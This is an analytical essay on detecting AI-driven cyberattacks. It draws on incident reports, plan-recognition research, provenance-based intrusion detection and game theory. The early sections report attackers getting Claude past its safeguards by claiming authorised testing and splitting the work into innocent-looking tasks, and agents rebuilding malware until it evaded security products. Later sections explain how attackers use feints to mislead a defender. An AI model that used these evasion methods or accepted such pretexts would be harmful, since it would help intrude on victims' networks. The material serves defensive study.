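A model provider usually has the clearest view of the plan. In GTG-1002, Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude, including the detailed notes Claude kept on each attack's progress. But each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the attackers claimed to be doing authorised security testing. Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity, which fits the evidence that monitors catch more when they read whole exchanges.

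A provider can see only activity on its own service. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, but exploit_agent combined models from several sources, including some that ran on the attackers' own systems. A provider also has to rely partly on the model's reports about the target's network, and Claude's reports in GTG-1002 were sometimes false.

Even the name on an account can mislead a provider. Anthropic describes criminals who stole victims' keys for paid AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Until someone discovered the theft, the requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer, and that customer's usage history would have mixed honest work with the attack.

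A network owner sees the effects of the attacker's plan. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) summarises a bulletin in which Italy's national incident response team says that each action by an attacking agent looks like normal traffic. To detect an attack, a defender has to consider where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order things happen. In the credential theft that Google investigated, even the origin was little help, because the traffic came from the victim's own addresses.

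A network owner's best evidence of a plan is the order of events. A new login followed by a search for databases and then a large transfer suggests theft, even when each event has an innocent explanation. But the owner sees only its own part of the campaign. Each of GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets could examine its own logs without learning that the same attackers were working on the others, so a pattern obvious across targets might have been invisible to each of them.

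Attackers can also change that pattern while a defender is watching. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency reports that AI agents switch methods when a defence responds. By late November 2026 it had confirmed five attacks by such agents, four of them successful, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. A defender who treats every change of method as a separate incident may miss that the attacker still has the same goal.

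Outside investigators can sometimes examine attackers' systems directly because attackers leave their servers open to the internet. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators have found about 1,000 suspected servers since October. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX, one of the penetration-testing systems that Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes as a means of highly automated intrusion. The servers that TrendAI examined held target lists, scripts, logs and command histories. TrendAI could use these to reconstruct how CyberStrikeAI divided its work, but not to identify which AI models the attackers had used.

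Such servers also help investigators avoid overestimating the AI's role. TrendAI examined two further operations against Japan in which people remained in charge. In one, an operator used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building during a 24-day campaign. In the other, AI seems only to have helped write the tools. With only the logs, the owner of an attacked network would have had trouble telling these operations apart. But evidence from such servers often arrives after the damage, and only when the attacker has been careless.

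### Fast and noisy, through familiar weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that these attacks mostly make old problems more urgent. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Yet none of the weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they would not normally have had. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

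TrendAI reached a similar conclusion from evidence on the attackers' servers. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), a Japanese report whose title means "Not only ARTEX", notes that the role of AI varied from case to case but that attackers still got in through outdated, exposed systems and faulty settings. The Hacker News quotes TrendAI as saying that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Defenders can address these weaknesses through measures such as patching and segmentation without knowing who will attack or why.

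The agents also search exhaustively, which according to the NCSC makes the current tools easy to detect. Google likewise found that fully autonomous attacks left conspicuous traces. This is compatible with the Italian finding that each action looks normal. Thousands of login attempts in an hour are suspicious even if each one is unremarkable, and a defender can count them without working out the attacker's goal.

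An intruder's noise helps defenders only if they can respond in time. Riley describes how researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in print-management software within a day of their disclosure. Three days later, a campaign that probably also used language models hit hundreds of organisations. In one case, the attackers went from a first foothold to control of the network's accounts within minutes. An accurate alert would have been of little use if an analyst read it the next morning. The defender would have needed either an automatic response or a network in which one foothold did not give such quick access to everything else.

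"Familiar" also covers both a flaw that an owner has ignored for five years and one patched yesterday, and exploit_agent targets the second kind. Some attacks use previously unknown flaws. Otto reports that Google counted 22 of these under attack in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, although those figures don't show how many of the attacks involved AI. Speed also has drawbacks for attackers. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the October patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP, and most did not work.

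The evidence that AI attacks are noisy also suffers from selection bias, because agencies can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and investigators learn most from attackers who leave their servers exposed. GTG-20006 is a counterexample to the claim that AI attacks are noisy, since its agents kept rebuilding malware until security products stopped detecting it. Anthropic could observe this only because the group used Claude. The NCSC itself warns that the noise may not last if the makers of future tools prioritize stealth.

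## Can a defender work out an attacker's plan from its actions?

A defender can often identify an attacker's goal from part of its activity if the defender has a complete list of possible goals and reliable observations, and the attacker takes a fairly direct route. Plan-recognition programs have done well in tests that meet these conditions. Real logs seldom meet them, and systems built for real logs mostly just detect an attack, though some also estimate which stage it has reached. An attacker can also try to mislead the defender, which usually requires extra steps but may not require many.

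### A library of attack plans

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) gives the defender a plan library that breaks each possible goal into ordered steps. In its simplified example, stealing data takes five steps: scan the system, break in, gain full control, export the data and clean up the traces. Vandalism, such as defacing a web page, begins with the same scan and break-in.

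Their program works through the observed actions in order. For each goal the attacker might have, it keeps a set of pending actions, those that earlier actions have made possible. At the end, it lists the goals and histories that fit the record and gives each a probability.

Attackers hide some of their steps, so the program looks for signs of missing ones. If someone gains full control of a machine and the record shows no break-in, the program infers that it missed one. It also infers hidden steps from their effects. For example, a defender may not see the attacker clean up, but deleted event logs are hard to overlook.

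Suppose the defender sees a break-in, later finds the logs deleted, and assumes that it missed at most three actions. It must have missed a scan before the break-in and a clean-up before the logs were deleted, and it may have missed one more action. Nine histories fit these constraints. One could serve either theft or vandalism, two fit only theft, and two fit only vandalism. The other four include a second scan and imply that the attacker has two goals at once, which is much less likely. Theft and vandalism are therefore equally likely. The defender has reconstructed much of the attack but can't tell which goal it serves, because everything it saw fits both.

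Geib and Goldman assumed that the defender knows the maximum number of hidden actions and that all reports are true and in the right order. They thought both assumptions could be relaxed. The hostile attacker in their model hides real actions but never stages false ones.

In 2009, they returned to the problem with plan-tree grammars, which treat plan recognition as parsing. A plan-tree grammar describes how actions form subtasks and goals, much as a grammar of English describes how words form phrases and sentences. The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* cites their network-security version as an example of a hierarchical plan library.

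As with ATT&CK labels, the hierarchy in such a library is part of the defender's description, and an attack can fit it even if the attacker has no planner. The main drawback is that someone has to write the library, and the program cannot recognise a plan that is not in it.

### Comparing the cheapest plans

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, removed the need for a library. Their method starts from a list of actions with preconditions and effects, the same kind of description that the attack tool Bounty Hunter uses to plan. For each candidate goal G, an ordinary planning program solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in the right order, with cost c(G, O), and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost c(G, not O). The method then takes the difference:

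Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

A negative difference means that an agent pursuing G would have to go out of its way to avoid the observed actions. A positive difference means that the observed actions are a detour. Ramírez and Geffner assume that cheaper plans are exponentially more likely, so the odds of seeing O under goal G are exp(−βΔ) to 1. As a probability, this is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ(G, O))).

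The rationality parameter β > 0 sets how strongly the agent prefers low-cost plans. The agent almost always chooses the lowest-cost plan when β is large, and cost hardly affects its choice when β is close to zero. Bayes' rule then gives each goal a probability proportional to P(O | G) times the goal's prior probability.

The comparison with plans that avoid O matters because many actions are compatible with several goals. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can't move diagonally and has three possible goals, one straight above it, one above and to the left, and one above and to the right. If its first move is up, that rules out none of the goals, because a shortest route to each can start that way. But starting in another direction would lengthen only the route to the goal straight above, so that goal becomes the most likely.

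This method infers what an agent is trying to do using a single list of actions and a set of goals, with no hierarchy. A defender can therefore infer an attacker's intent without modelling the attacker as a planner and an executor.

### One observed step in the running example

In the invented company from the start, an attacker outside the gateway wants either the database or the server. Suppose the defender sees it probe a reporting tool that draws on the database. Counting each action as a cost of 1, the cheapest plans are as follows:

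| Attacker's goal | Cheapest plan with the probe | Cheapest plan without it | Difference | Chance of the probe if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Server | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.12 |

The two goals were equally likely before this one observation, so the probability that the attacker is after the database is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88, or odds of about seven to one.

This result depends heavily on β. With β at 0.5 the probability is 0.73, and with β at 0.1 it is 0.55. Some AI attackers probably have a low β. Without Incalmo's help, for example, language models often pursued tasks that were irrelevant to the attack. A defender that assumed β = 1 for such an attacker would be far too confident. Stronger models may take more direct routes, which would make their goals easier to infer.

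Missed observations can also mislead the defender. If its sensors miss the probe and the defender draws no conclusion from the silence, the odds stay even. If the defender wrongly believes that it would always notice a probe, it treats the silence as evidence for the server, and the database's probability drops to 0.12. If it believes that it notices half of all probes, the probability drops to 0.37. False alerts also weaken the inference. If an alert fires for 80% of real probes and 20% of the time when there is no probe, it raises the database's probability to 0.73 rather than 0.88.

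The prior matters just as much. If nine in ten attackers wanted the server, the same probe would put the probability that the target is the database at 0.45. The calculation also assumes that the probe came from an attacker. On a real network, it may have come from an employee trying out the reporting tool, and a defender would need to include that explanation with its own, probably much larger, prior.

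Ramírez and Geffner also point out a flaw in their shortcut, which compares only the best plan that includes the observed step with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the step, the formula gives the step a probability of one half, although counting the plans would give one in four. An attacker with many similar routes through a network would cause this error.

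### How little does the observer need to see?

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on a hacking problem adapted from Geib and Goldman's plan library. The hacker could be trying to gain access to servers, vandalise them, steal from them or do some combination of these. The problem had up to 20 machines with nine possible actions on each, and the recogniser chose among 15 candidate goals on average.

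With a random 10% of the hacker's actions visible, or about two from a plan of 18, the true goal always ranked first, but an average of 1.8 goals tied for that place. With half of the actions visible, the true goal was always the only one ranked first. The exact calculation took between 26 seconds and about three minutes per problem. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under six seconds and did almost as well.

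These results overstate how well the method would work as an early warning system. The visible actions came from anywhere in the plan, so a sample of two could include the theft itself. The hackers also followed optimal plans, and every observation was correct. A defender at the gateway sees only the beginning of an attack, where plans with different goals tend to look alike.

Later methods made recognition faster. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) uses shared steps, which every successful plan for a goal must include. A program finds each goal's shared steps in advance, then checks what fraction of them it has seen. On a hacking problem with 70% of actions visible, the method identified the true goal every time in roughly a tenth of a second. Getting a clean list of the attacker's actions is therefore a bigger obstacle than speed.

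### From system events to attack stages

A single computer can record tens of millions of events a day, such as a program opening a file or sending data. The records don't label any of these events as a break-in. Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018), in *HOLMES*, built a detector that turns such events into attack steps in real time:

1. HOLMES joins the events into a provenance graph, which links programs, files and network connections by the flow of information between them.
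2. Hand-written rules pick out patterns that correspond to ATT&CK techniques, such as a program running a file that came from an untrusted address.
3. HOLMES assigns each technique to one of seven attack stages and links it to the techniques it depended on.

The rules draw on knowledge of how attacks unfold. They treat data leaving the network as a sensitive leak only if information has flowed to that point from both an earlier break-in and a search for sensitive material. This filters out many innocent events that would look suspicious on their own.

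Provenance graphs also contain accidental links. For example, a web server that an attacker has taken over may write to a log that an unrelated program later reads. HOLMES estimates how many separate programs an attacker would have to compromise to control the whole path between two events, and ignores links that would require more than three.

It then scores each connected group of techniques:

score = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

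S is the severity of the worst technique at each stage, from 2 for low to 10 for critical, or 1 if nothing matched. The weights w rise from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. Because the formula multiplies, a chain of steps scores far higher than the same steps would if scored separately. One low-severity event at the first stage scores 2.1, while an attack through a malicious website that reached five stages scored over 1.1 million.

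Professional attackers working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, carried out nine attacks to test HOLMES, which made up less than 0.001% of 20 days of log data. Innocent activity scored at most 338. The lowest-scoring attack scored 608 and the other eight at least 25,000, so any threshold between 338 and 608 separated the attacks from innocent activity without error. In one case, HOLMES reduced ten million records to a graph of 16 steps that an analyst could read.

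Since Milajerdi and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing these scores, the perfect separation is weak evidence of how HOLMES would handle new attacks. A two-week live test was stricter, because they fixed every setting beforehand and did not know what the attackers would do. They found no missed attacks, but administrators who logged in from unfamiliar addresses caused some false alarms. Two further weeks without attacks produced no false alarms. The live threshold was 1,378, so HOLMES would have missed the 608-point attack from the first test. That attack was incomplete and had done no harm, but a defender who wants early warning needs to catch attacks at that stage.

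HOLMES shows that software can recover the stages of an attack from raw logs. It does not distinguish between an attacker's possible goals, and its "complete mission" stage covers both leaking data and destroying a system. In the running example, it might report that an intruder had broken in and started looking around, but it would not estimate how likely the target was to be the database rather than the server.

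### What the simpler detectors show

Later research systems relied less on written rules. They learned what normal activity looks like in a provenance graph and flagged departures from it, often using elaborate neural networks. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt eight leading systems in one framework and tested them under the same conditions. A simple neural network gave the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets and was also lighter and faster.

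Velox is a simple detector that looks at one event at a time and doesn't model a chain of steps. It predicts an event's type from the names of the two things involved, such as a program's command line and a file's path. If the prediction is badly wrong, Velox treats the event as suspicious.

Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, attribute part of the earlier systems' apparent success to how researchers had labelled the data. Some had marked everything within two links of a malicious item as malicious. This labelling put the number of malicious items in the thousands, but a manual check found between 41 and 123. A system could therefore score well while giving analysts many irrelevant alerts.

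These results concern detection and do not show whether inferring intent is worthwhile. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) lists the framework's eight systems by name, and HOLMES is not among them. The main measure rewards a system for finding at least one sign of every attack with few false alarms. No system had to name the attacker's goal or stage, so a detector can score perfectly without distinguishing theft from sabotage.

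The comparison still counts against a weaker claim, that a defender has to model how the parts of an attack fit together to notice it. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler method, which listed the program names and paths seen during training and flagged anything new. This method matched or beat the chosen learned detectors on key measures across four DARPA datasets.

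The datasets may be too easy to settle the question. Bilot and Pasquier cite evidence that the innocent activity in them is partly artificial and the attacks are unusually easy to spot. The HOLMES tests came from the same DARPA programme, so the wide gap between HOLMES's scores for innocent activity and for most attacks may be partly due to the same flaws.

Guerra and colleagues also distinguish raising an alert from reconstructing an attack. Several systems found some sign of an attack but recovered too few of the programs involved to support an investigation. On Theia, the dataset with the fullest descriptions of programs and files, their own more complex model recovered more of these programs than the other learned detectors. Plan recognition depends on reconstructing the attack. A detector that flags one malicious program gives a plan recogniser one observation, and in the running example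 that observation is useful only because it is more likely under one goal than the other.

A direct test of intent inference would use attacks that begin with similar actions but have different goals. It would measure how early a system identified the right goal, how often it was wrong, and how it handled similar actions by administrators.

### Language models as plan recognisers

Language models may reduce the need for written rules, because their training already covers a good deal about how attacks unfold. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read the logs from a two-day exercise in which professionals attacked a simulated company network. The model grouped related log entries into actions, then matched each action to ATT&CK techniques. The traffic was encrypted, so the model could not read its contents.

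The attackers had kept notes on their actions and reasons, so Hans and colleagues could compare the tactics the model identified with those another language-model system had extracted from the notes. When the model named a tactic, it was usually right. It detected over 90% of the early stages that are visible from outside, but far fewer of the later stages and those that take place inside a machine. For example, it often missed data leaving the network. The model was therefore weakest at the stages that would have revealed the attackers' final goal.

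Other systems read records from the computers themselves. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) uses a language model to label each attack step with a tactic and write an account of the attack. *HIDBench* (2026) tests models on a similar task. Taking a majority vote over several answers improved detection, while having a model review its own answer had mixed results. An account of past steps can help an analyst understand an attack, but even a good one does not predict the attacker's goal.

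Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested goal inference directly, though on standard planning puzzles rather than intrusions. Each model received the rules, a list of candidate goals and some of an agent's actions. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model ranked first:

| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions visible | Correct with all actions visible |
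|---|---|---|
| Shared steps, no language model | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

The lead of gpt-oss-20b at 10% is misleading because it named an average of 4.9 goals as joint favourites, compared with 1.3 for the method based on shared steps. After adjusting for the number of goals named, the shared-steps method scored 39.4% and gpt-oss-20b scored 27.6%. GPT-4o hardly improved when given more evidence, which suggests that its answers were guesses based on general knowledge of the puzzles. Its stated reasons sometimes contradicted its scores.

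The models had to give their scores before explaining them, which may have hurt some models' performance. The small gpt-oss model also produced about six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so the difference between them may reflect how long each reasoned. All of these models were well behind the best of December 2026. A 2019 method that uses no language model did the task at least as well and took about three seconds, once someone had written down the rules and the goals. Language models would be more useful for turning messy logs into the clean list of actions that such a method needs.

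A defender may also be able to infer what kind of attacker it faces. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) aims to identify the language model and scaffold behind an attack from the requests and commands sent to a decoy machine. Knowing that a particular model tends to wander or to take direct routes could help a defender choose a realistic β, even though the attacker's goal remains unknown.

### Attackers who mislead on purpose

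An attacker's plan can be hard to infer even when the attacker isn't trying to hide it, because different goals may call for the same actions. *SHERLOC* (2026) shows that even in a simple, controlled setting, an observed attack generally does not reveal exactly what the attacker knew, could do and wanted, because several combinations of these could have produced the same behaviour. A defender can at best narrow the possibilities to a set, which may be enough if the same response would work against all of them.

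Deception enlarges the set of plans that could explain an attacker's actions. Most plan-recognition methods assume that the agent does not know anyone is watching, according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. An intruder usually does know. In 2017, Masters and Sardina wrote an influential account of deceptive path planning, in which an agent has to reach a destination without an observer guessing which one. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) explains that they distinguished simulation, or "showing the false", from dissimulation, or "hiding the real". An attacker simulates by heading for a decoy and dissimulates by hiding its true target.

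*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) gives a formula for the first kind, which it calls exaggeration. At each step, the agent pays a cost of

1 + P(true goal) − P(most likely decoy),

where the probabilities are the observer's. The cost is 0 if the observer is certain of the decoy and 2 if it is certain of the truth. The agent keeps the total low but must still reach its real goal.

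In the running example, an attacker that wants the server can make such a feint by probing the reporting tool. The defender then assigns a probability of 0.88 to the database and 0.12 to the server, so the attacker's cost at that step is 0.24.

One argument for the defender is that deception takes the attacker extra effort. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) treats exaggeration as a trade-off between an efficient path and a detour towards a false goal. In the attack on the server, the feint increases the number of steps from six to eight. If each step has a 10% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert rises from 47% to 57%.

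The effort of running a few extra commands may not deter an AI attacker, because they require very little computing. The added risk of detection matters more, but only if the defender's sensors are good and somebody acts on the alerts.

A defender who expects feints can also discount suspicious evidence. Suppose half of the attackers who want the server make this feint and everyone else behaves as before. The probe then raises the probability that the database is the target to only 0.61. If all the attackers who want the server feint, the probability is 0.47, slightly lower than before the probe. The defender is no longer badly misled but learns almost nothing from the probe, which may be enough for the attacker's purposes.

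Hiding the real goal can take even less effort than a feint. In the path-planning research, an ambiguous agent keeps its destination unclear for as long as it can, often by taking a longer route that runs between the possible destinations. A network intruder may not need a longer route, because it has to scan, break in and gain privileges whatever its goal is, so its easiest plan is already ambiguous.

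The other reply is that the attacker's actions must stop being ambiguous before it reaches its goal. At some point it must turn towards the database or the server, and from then on its actions reveal which one it is after. This can happen late even when an agent isn't trying to deceive. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent wanders across a grid with six possible destinations. Three are tied as the most likely until the third step, two are the most likely after the seventh, and the true destination becomes the single most likely only after the eleventh.

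The turning point helps a defender only if it leaves time to act. An agent on a large grid may have many moves left after it turns, but the last step on a network could be a single command to copy a database or shut down a server. Against intruders as fast as those who exploited the print-management flaws, a defender might learn the goal too late to act on it.

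## When does knowing the attacker's intent lead to a better response?

An estimate of the attacker's goal is useful only if it changes what the defender does, and game theory gives a reason to doubt that the defender needs one. If one side's gain is always the other side's loss, the defender has a strategy that guarantees a certain result against every possible attacker, whether or not the attacker uses a planner. But a defender that relies on this strategy can miss better results against a particular attacker. In tests, defenders that recognised a predictable attacker did much better by switching to a response trained for it, but nearly all of those attackers were programs that could not change their behaviour in response.

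### A response that works against any attacker

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let U(x, y) be the defender's expected payoff when it uses strategy x and the attacker uses strategy y. The least that the defender can expect from x is

W(x) = min U(x, y),

where the minimum runs over every strategy y open to the attacker. The worst-case strategy, also called maximin, is the x with the highest W(x), and this highest figure is the value of the game, v. The minimum covers attacks of any length, however the attacker plans them. A planner and an executor together still produce some sequence of actions, and the guarantee already allows for it.

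*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) defines the exploitability of a strategy x as v − W(x), the amount by which its worst-case payoff W(x) falls below the value of the game v. A worst-case strategy has an exploitability of zero. If the attacker plays its own worst-case strategy, the defender cannot do better than v, even with a perfect model of the attacker.

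In the running example, suppose the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Protecting only the database or only the server can lose 10. Choosing between them by coin toss loses 5 on average against either kind of attacker. Cutting the gateway loses 3 against both, and no mixture of the three responses guarantees a smaller loss, so cutting the gateway is the worst-case strategy. The exploitability of protecting the database is 7, and that of the coin toss is 2.

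### What the guarantee leaves out

Finding a worst-case strategy can take too much computation. The two-player poker game that Johanson and colleagues studied has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they treated similar hands as identical and worked with a version of 6.45 billion states. A strategy that is safe in the simplified game may have weaknesses in the full one. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that a strategy may be exploitable even if it isn't designed to exploit an opponent. For a network, someone also has to model the game first, and the guarantee does not cover an attack through a flaw missing from that model.

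Real conflicts are also not zero-sum. Cutting the gateway costs the company 3 in lost service, but a thief gains nothing from that. The worst-case strategy's guarantee still holds, but the strategy may protect against attacks nobody wants to carry out. If no attacker had reason to disrupt the server, the company could protect the database and lose nothing. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, proposes a method for such games that weighs the player's confidence in a prediction against how much risk the player will accept.

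The guarantee is most wasteful against a predictable attacker. If 95% of attackers wanted the database, the defender would lose 0.5 on average by protecting it, but would still lose 3 by cutting the gateway.

### Using evidence without trusting it

A worst-case strategy can still respond to what the attacker does. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models network defence as a zero-sum game in which only the attacker knows its goal. Both sides know the possible goals and how likely each one is at the start. To update those probabilities, the defender would have to know how likely an attacker with each goal is to take each action, and a deceptive attacker will choose actions that mislead the defender.

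Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by solving a dual game, in which the attacker chooses its own goal and receives an extra payoff that depends on the choice. The defender's best strategy in the dual game also gives it the best worst-case result in the original game. To follow this strategy, the defender keeps one number for each possible goal and updates these numbers from the attacker's actions and the resulting states. It doesn't need to assume how an attacker with a given goal will behave.

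Zhang and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated attack graphs, which show the conditions an attacker can achieve and the exploits that lead from one to another. At each step, the defender chose which exploits to block. Attackers earned less against this defence than against one that had inferred their goals from earlier games and then treated those goals as fixed. The researchers think this is because an attacker can hide its goal for only so long before it has to pursue it.

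The attacker in this experiment could adapt, since the defence allows for any strategy the attacker might choose. However, both sides saw the full state of the network and each other's past actions, which is far more than a defender learns from its logs. The networks were also tiny, and the largest had ten conditions, which produced 64 states and 676 possible actions for each side.

### Is an estimate of 0.88 good enough?

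In the running example, after the attacker probes the reporting tool, the defender puts q, the probability that the attacker wants the database, at 0.88. Protecting the database has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − q), and cutting the gateway always loses 3, so protecting the database is better only if q exceeds 0.7. By the same reasoning, protecting the server is better only if q is below 0.3. For any estimate between 0.3 and 0.7, cutting the gateway remains the best choice.

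At 0.88, the expected loss from protecting the database is 1.2, so acting on the estimate saves 1.8. But the estimate depends on assumptions about the attacker, and several of the alternatives from the previous section reverse the decision:

| What is true of the attackers | Probability of the database after a probe | Expected loss from protecting the database | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| They strongly prefer short plans (β = 1) | 0.88 | 1.2 | Protect the database |
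| They prefer short plans less strongly (β = 0.5) | 0.73 | 2.7 | Protect the database |
| They hardly prefer short plans (β = 0.1) | 0.55 | 4.5 | Cut the gateway |
| Nine in ten want the server | 0.45 | 5.5 | Cut the gateway |
| Half of those who want the server feint | 0.61 | 3.9 | Cut the gateway |
| All of those who want the server feint | 0.47 | 5.3 | Cut the gateway |

The value of watching for the probe also depends on how reliable the sensors are. With reliable sensors, the absence of a probe is also informative, since it raises the probability that the server is the target to 0.88. Whether or not it sees a probe, the defender can then expect to lose 1.2 instead of 3. If the sensors miss one in five probes and raise a false alert in one in five cases without a probe, the expected loss rises to 2.7. Watching then reduces the expected loss by only 0.3, and that gain would disappear if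 waiting gave the attacker a head start.

If an attacker who wants the server feints, a defender that trusts the estimate of 0.88 protects the wrong target and loses 10. If a fraction f of the attackers who want the server do this, a defender that keeps trusting the estimate loses an average of

1.2 + 4.4f.

This loss exceeds 3 once about 41% of those attackers feint, and it reaches 5.6 when they all do. A defender that knew f could keep its average loss at or below 3, because it could always cut the gateway. But the attackers control f, and they have a reason to raise it as soon as feints start to work. If the defender has no evidence that feints are rare or disadvantage the attacker, the cautious choice is to cut the gateway and accept the loss of 3.

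### Compromises between trust and caution

A defender can also use a model of the attacker while limiting the damage if the model is wrong. Johanson and colleagues developed the restricted Nash response to do this. They assume an opponent that follows the model with probability p and otherwise chooses its own strategy, then calculate the best strategy for that game. Setting p to 0 gives a strategy that guards against the worst case, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model. They prove that each restricted response with p above 0 does as well against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable.

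They tried this on poker programs. To model a program, they typically observed it for 5 million hands and counted how often it chose each action in each situation. They then chose p so that the response had an exploitability of about 100, measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. The results for a weak program called A60 show the trade-off:

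| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to the model of A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Approximate worst-case strategy | 93 | 56 | 0, against itself |

The best response won a large amount from A60 but lost to every other program. The restricted response won over six times as much from A60 as the approximate worst-case strategy did, and its losses to other programs were small. However, Johanson and colleagues built seven restricted responses, each for a different program, and three of them did worse on average than the approximate worst-case strategy. A model of one opponent is therefore of limited use to a player who mostly meets others.

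Restricted responses also did better when the model was slightly out of date. Two of the programs were nearly identical. The best response to the first won 75 from the second, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response built for the second. The restricted response to the first won 105 from the second, 6 less than the restricted response built for the second. A defender may face a similar situation when attackers update their tools.

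The poker programs could not adapt, but the limit on losses would have held in the simplified game even if they had adapted. Getting a good enough model is a more serious obstacle for a network defender, because it will never see one attacker carry out close to 5 million intrusions.

A compromise is also less attractive in the running example than in poker. A poker player can take advantage of one bad habit and play cautiously otherwise, whereas protecting the database fails completely if the attacker wants the server. The restricted response is to cut the gateway unless p, the defender's confidence in the model that produced the estimate of 0.88, exceeds about 0.8. If the defender sometimes protects the database at random, each extra point of worst-case loss improves the expected result by only 0.26, even if the model is right. A defender with smaller measures available, such as closer monitoring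 of the database, might get a better trade-off.

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) looked for ways to exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing that the player's expected average payoff is at least the value of the game. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), an earlier paper had conjectured that this was impossible. Ganzfried and Sandholm's solution relies on gifts, which are mistakes by the opponent that give the player more than the value of the game. The player can risk the surplus from earlier gifts on exploiting the opponent and still keep the guarantee.

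The attacker in the running example can't give the defender a gift, because a defender who cuts the gateway loses exactly 3 whatever the attacker does. A defender following this method would therefore have no surplus to risk and would cut the gateway every time. Gifts are more likely on a large network, where an attacker can waste time or set off alarms. The method also depends on playing the same game repeatedly, and a company that has lost its database may not get another round to recover.

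Researchers are still refining these compromises. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adjusts p to the player's confidence in its model, within a fixed limit on exploitability. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies such a limit even to moves a player makes only to learn about its opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a player in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit weak strategies with essentially no expected risk. But *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the success of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited".

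### Telling two scripted attackers apart

The clearest evidence that recognising an attacker can help comes from the first CAGE challenge. It used the same two active attackers as CAGE 2, the direct B-line and the more exploratory Meander. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that participants had to defend the network without knowing which one they faced.

Foley, Highnam and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the winning entry. They trained one defender against each attacker, then trained a controller that chose between the two defenders at every step. In training, the controller faced a random attacker in each episode. They compared it with a version that always knew the attacker and one that chose a defender at random. Scores closer to zero are better:

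| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against B-line only | −10.80 | −61.05 | −35.93 |
| Trained against Meander only | −38.52 | −7.06 | −22.79 |
| Controller chooses between them | −11.01 | −5.84 | −8.43 |
| Right defender every time | −10.70 | −6.12 | −8.41 |
| Random choice | −41.68 | −33.52 | −37.60 |

Using the wrong specialist lowered the score by about 28 points against B-line and 54 against Meander. The controller avoided nearly all of this loss and did as well as a defender that was told which attacker it faced. Its slight lead over that defender against Meander is probably noise, since the same Meander specialist scored −7.06 on its own and −6.12 when it was chosen every time.

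These scores also show how much identifying the attacker helped. A defender that had to choose between the two specialists before each episode, without knowing the attacker, would get its best worst-case average by picking the B-line specialist 39% of the time. It would then average about −28 against either attacker, whereas the controller never averaged worse than about −11. Blind choice is a weak baseline, though. Foley and colleagues did not include one policy trained against both attackers, which might have done much better than blind choice without identifying either.

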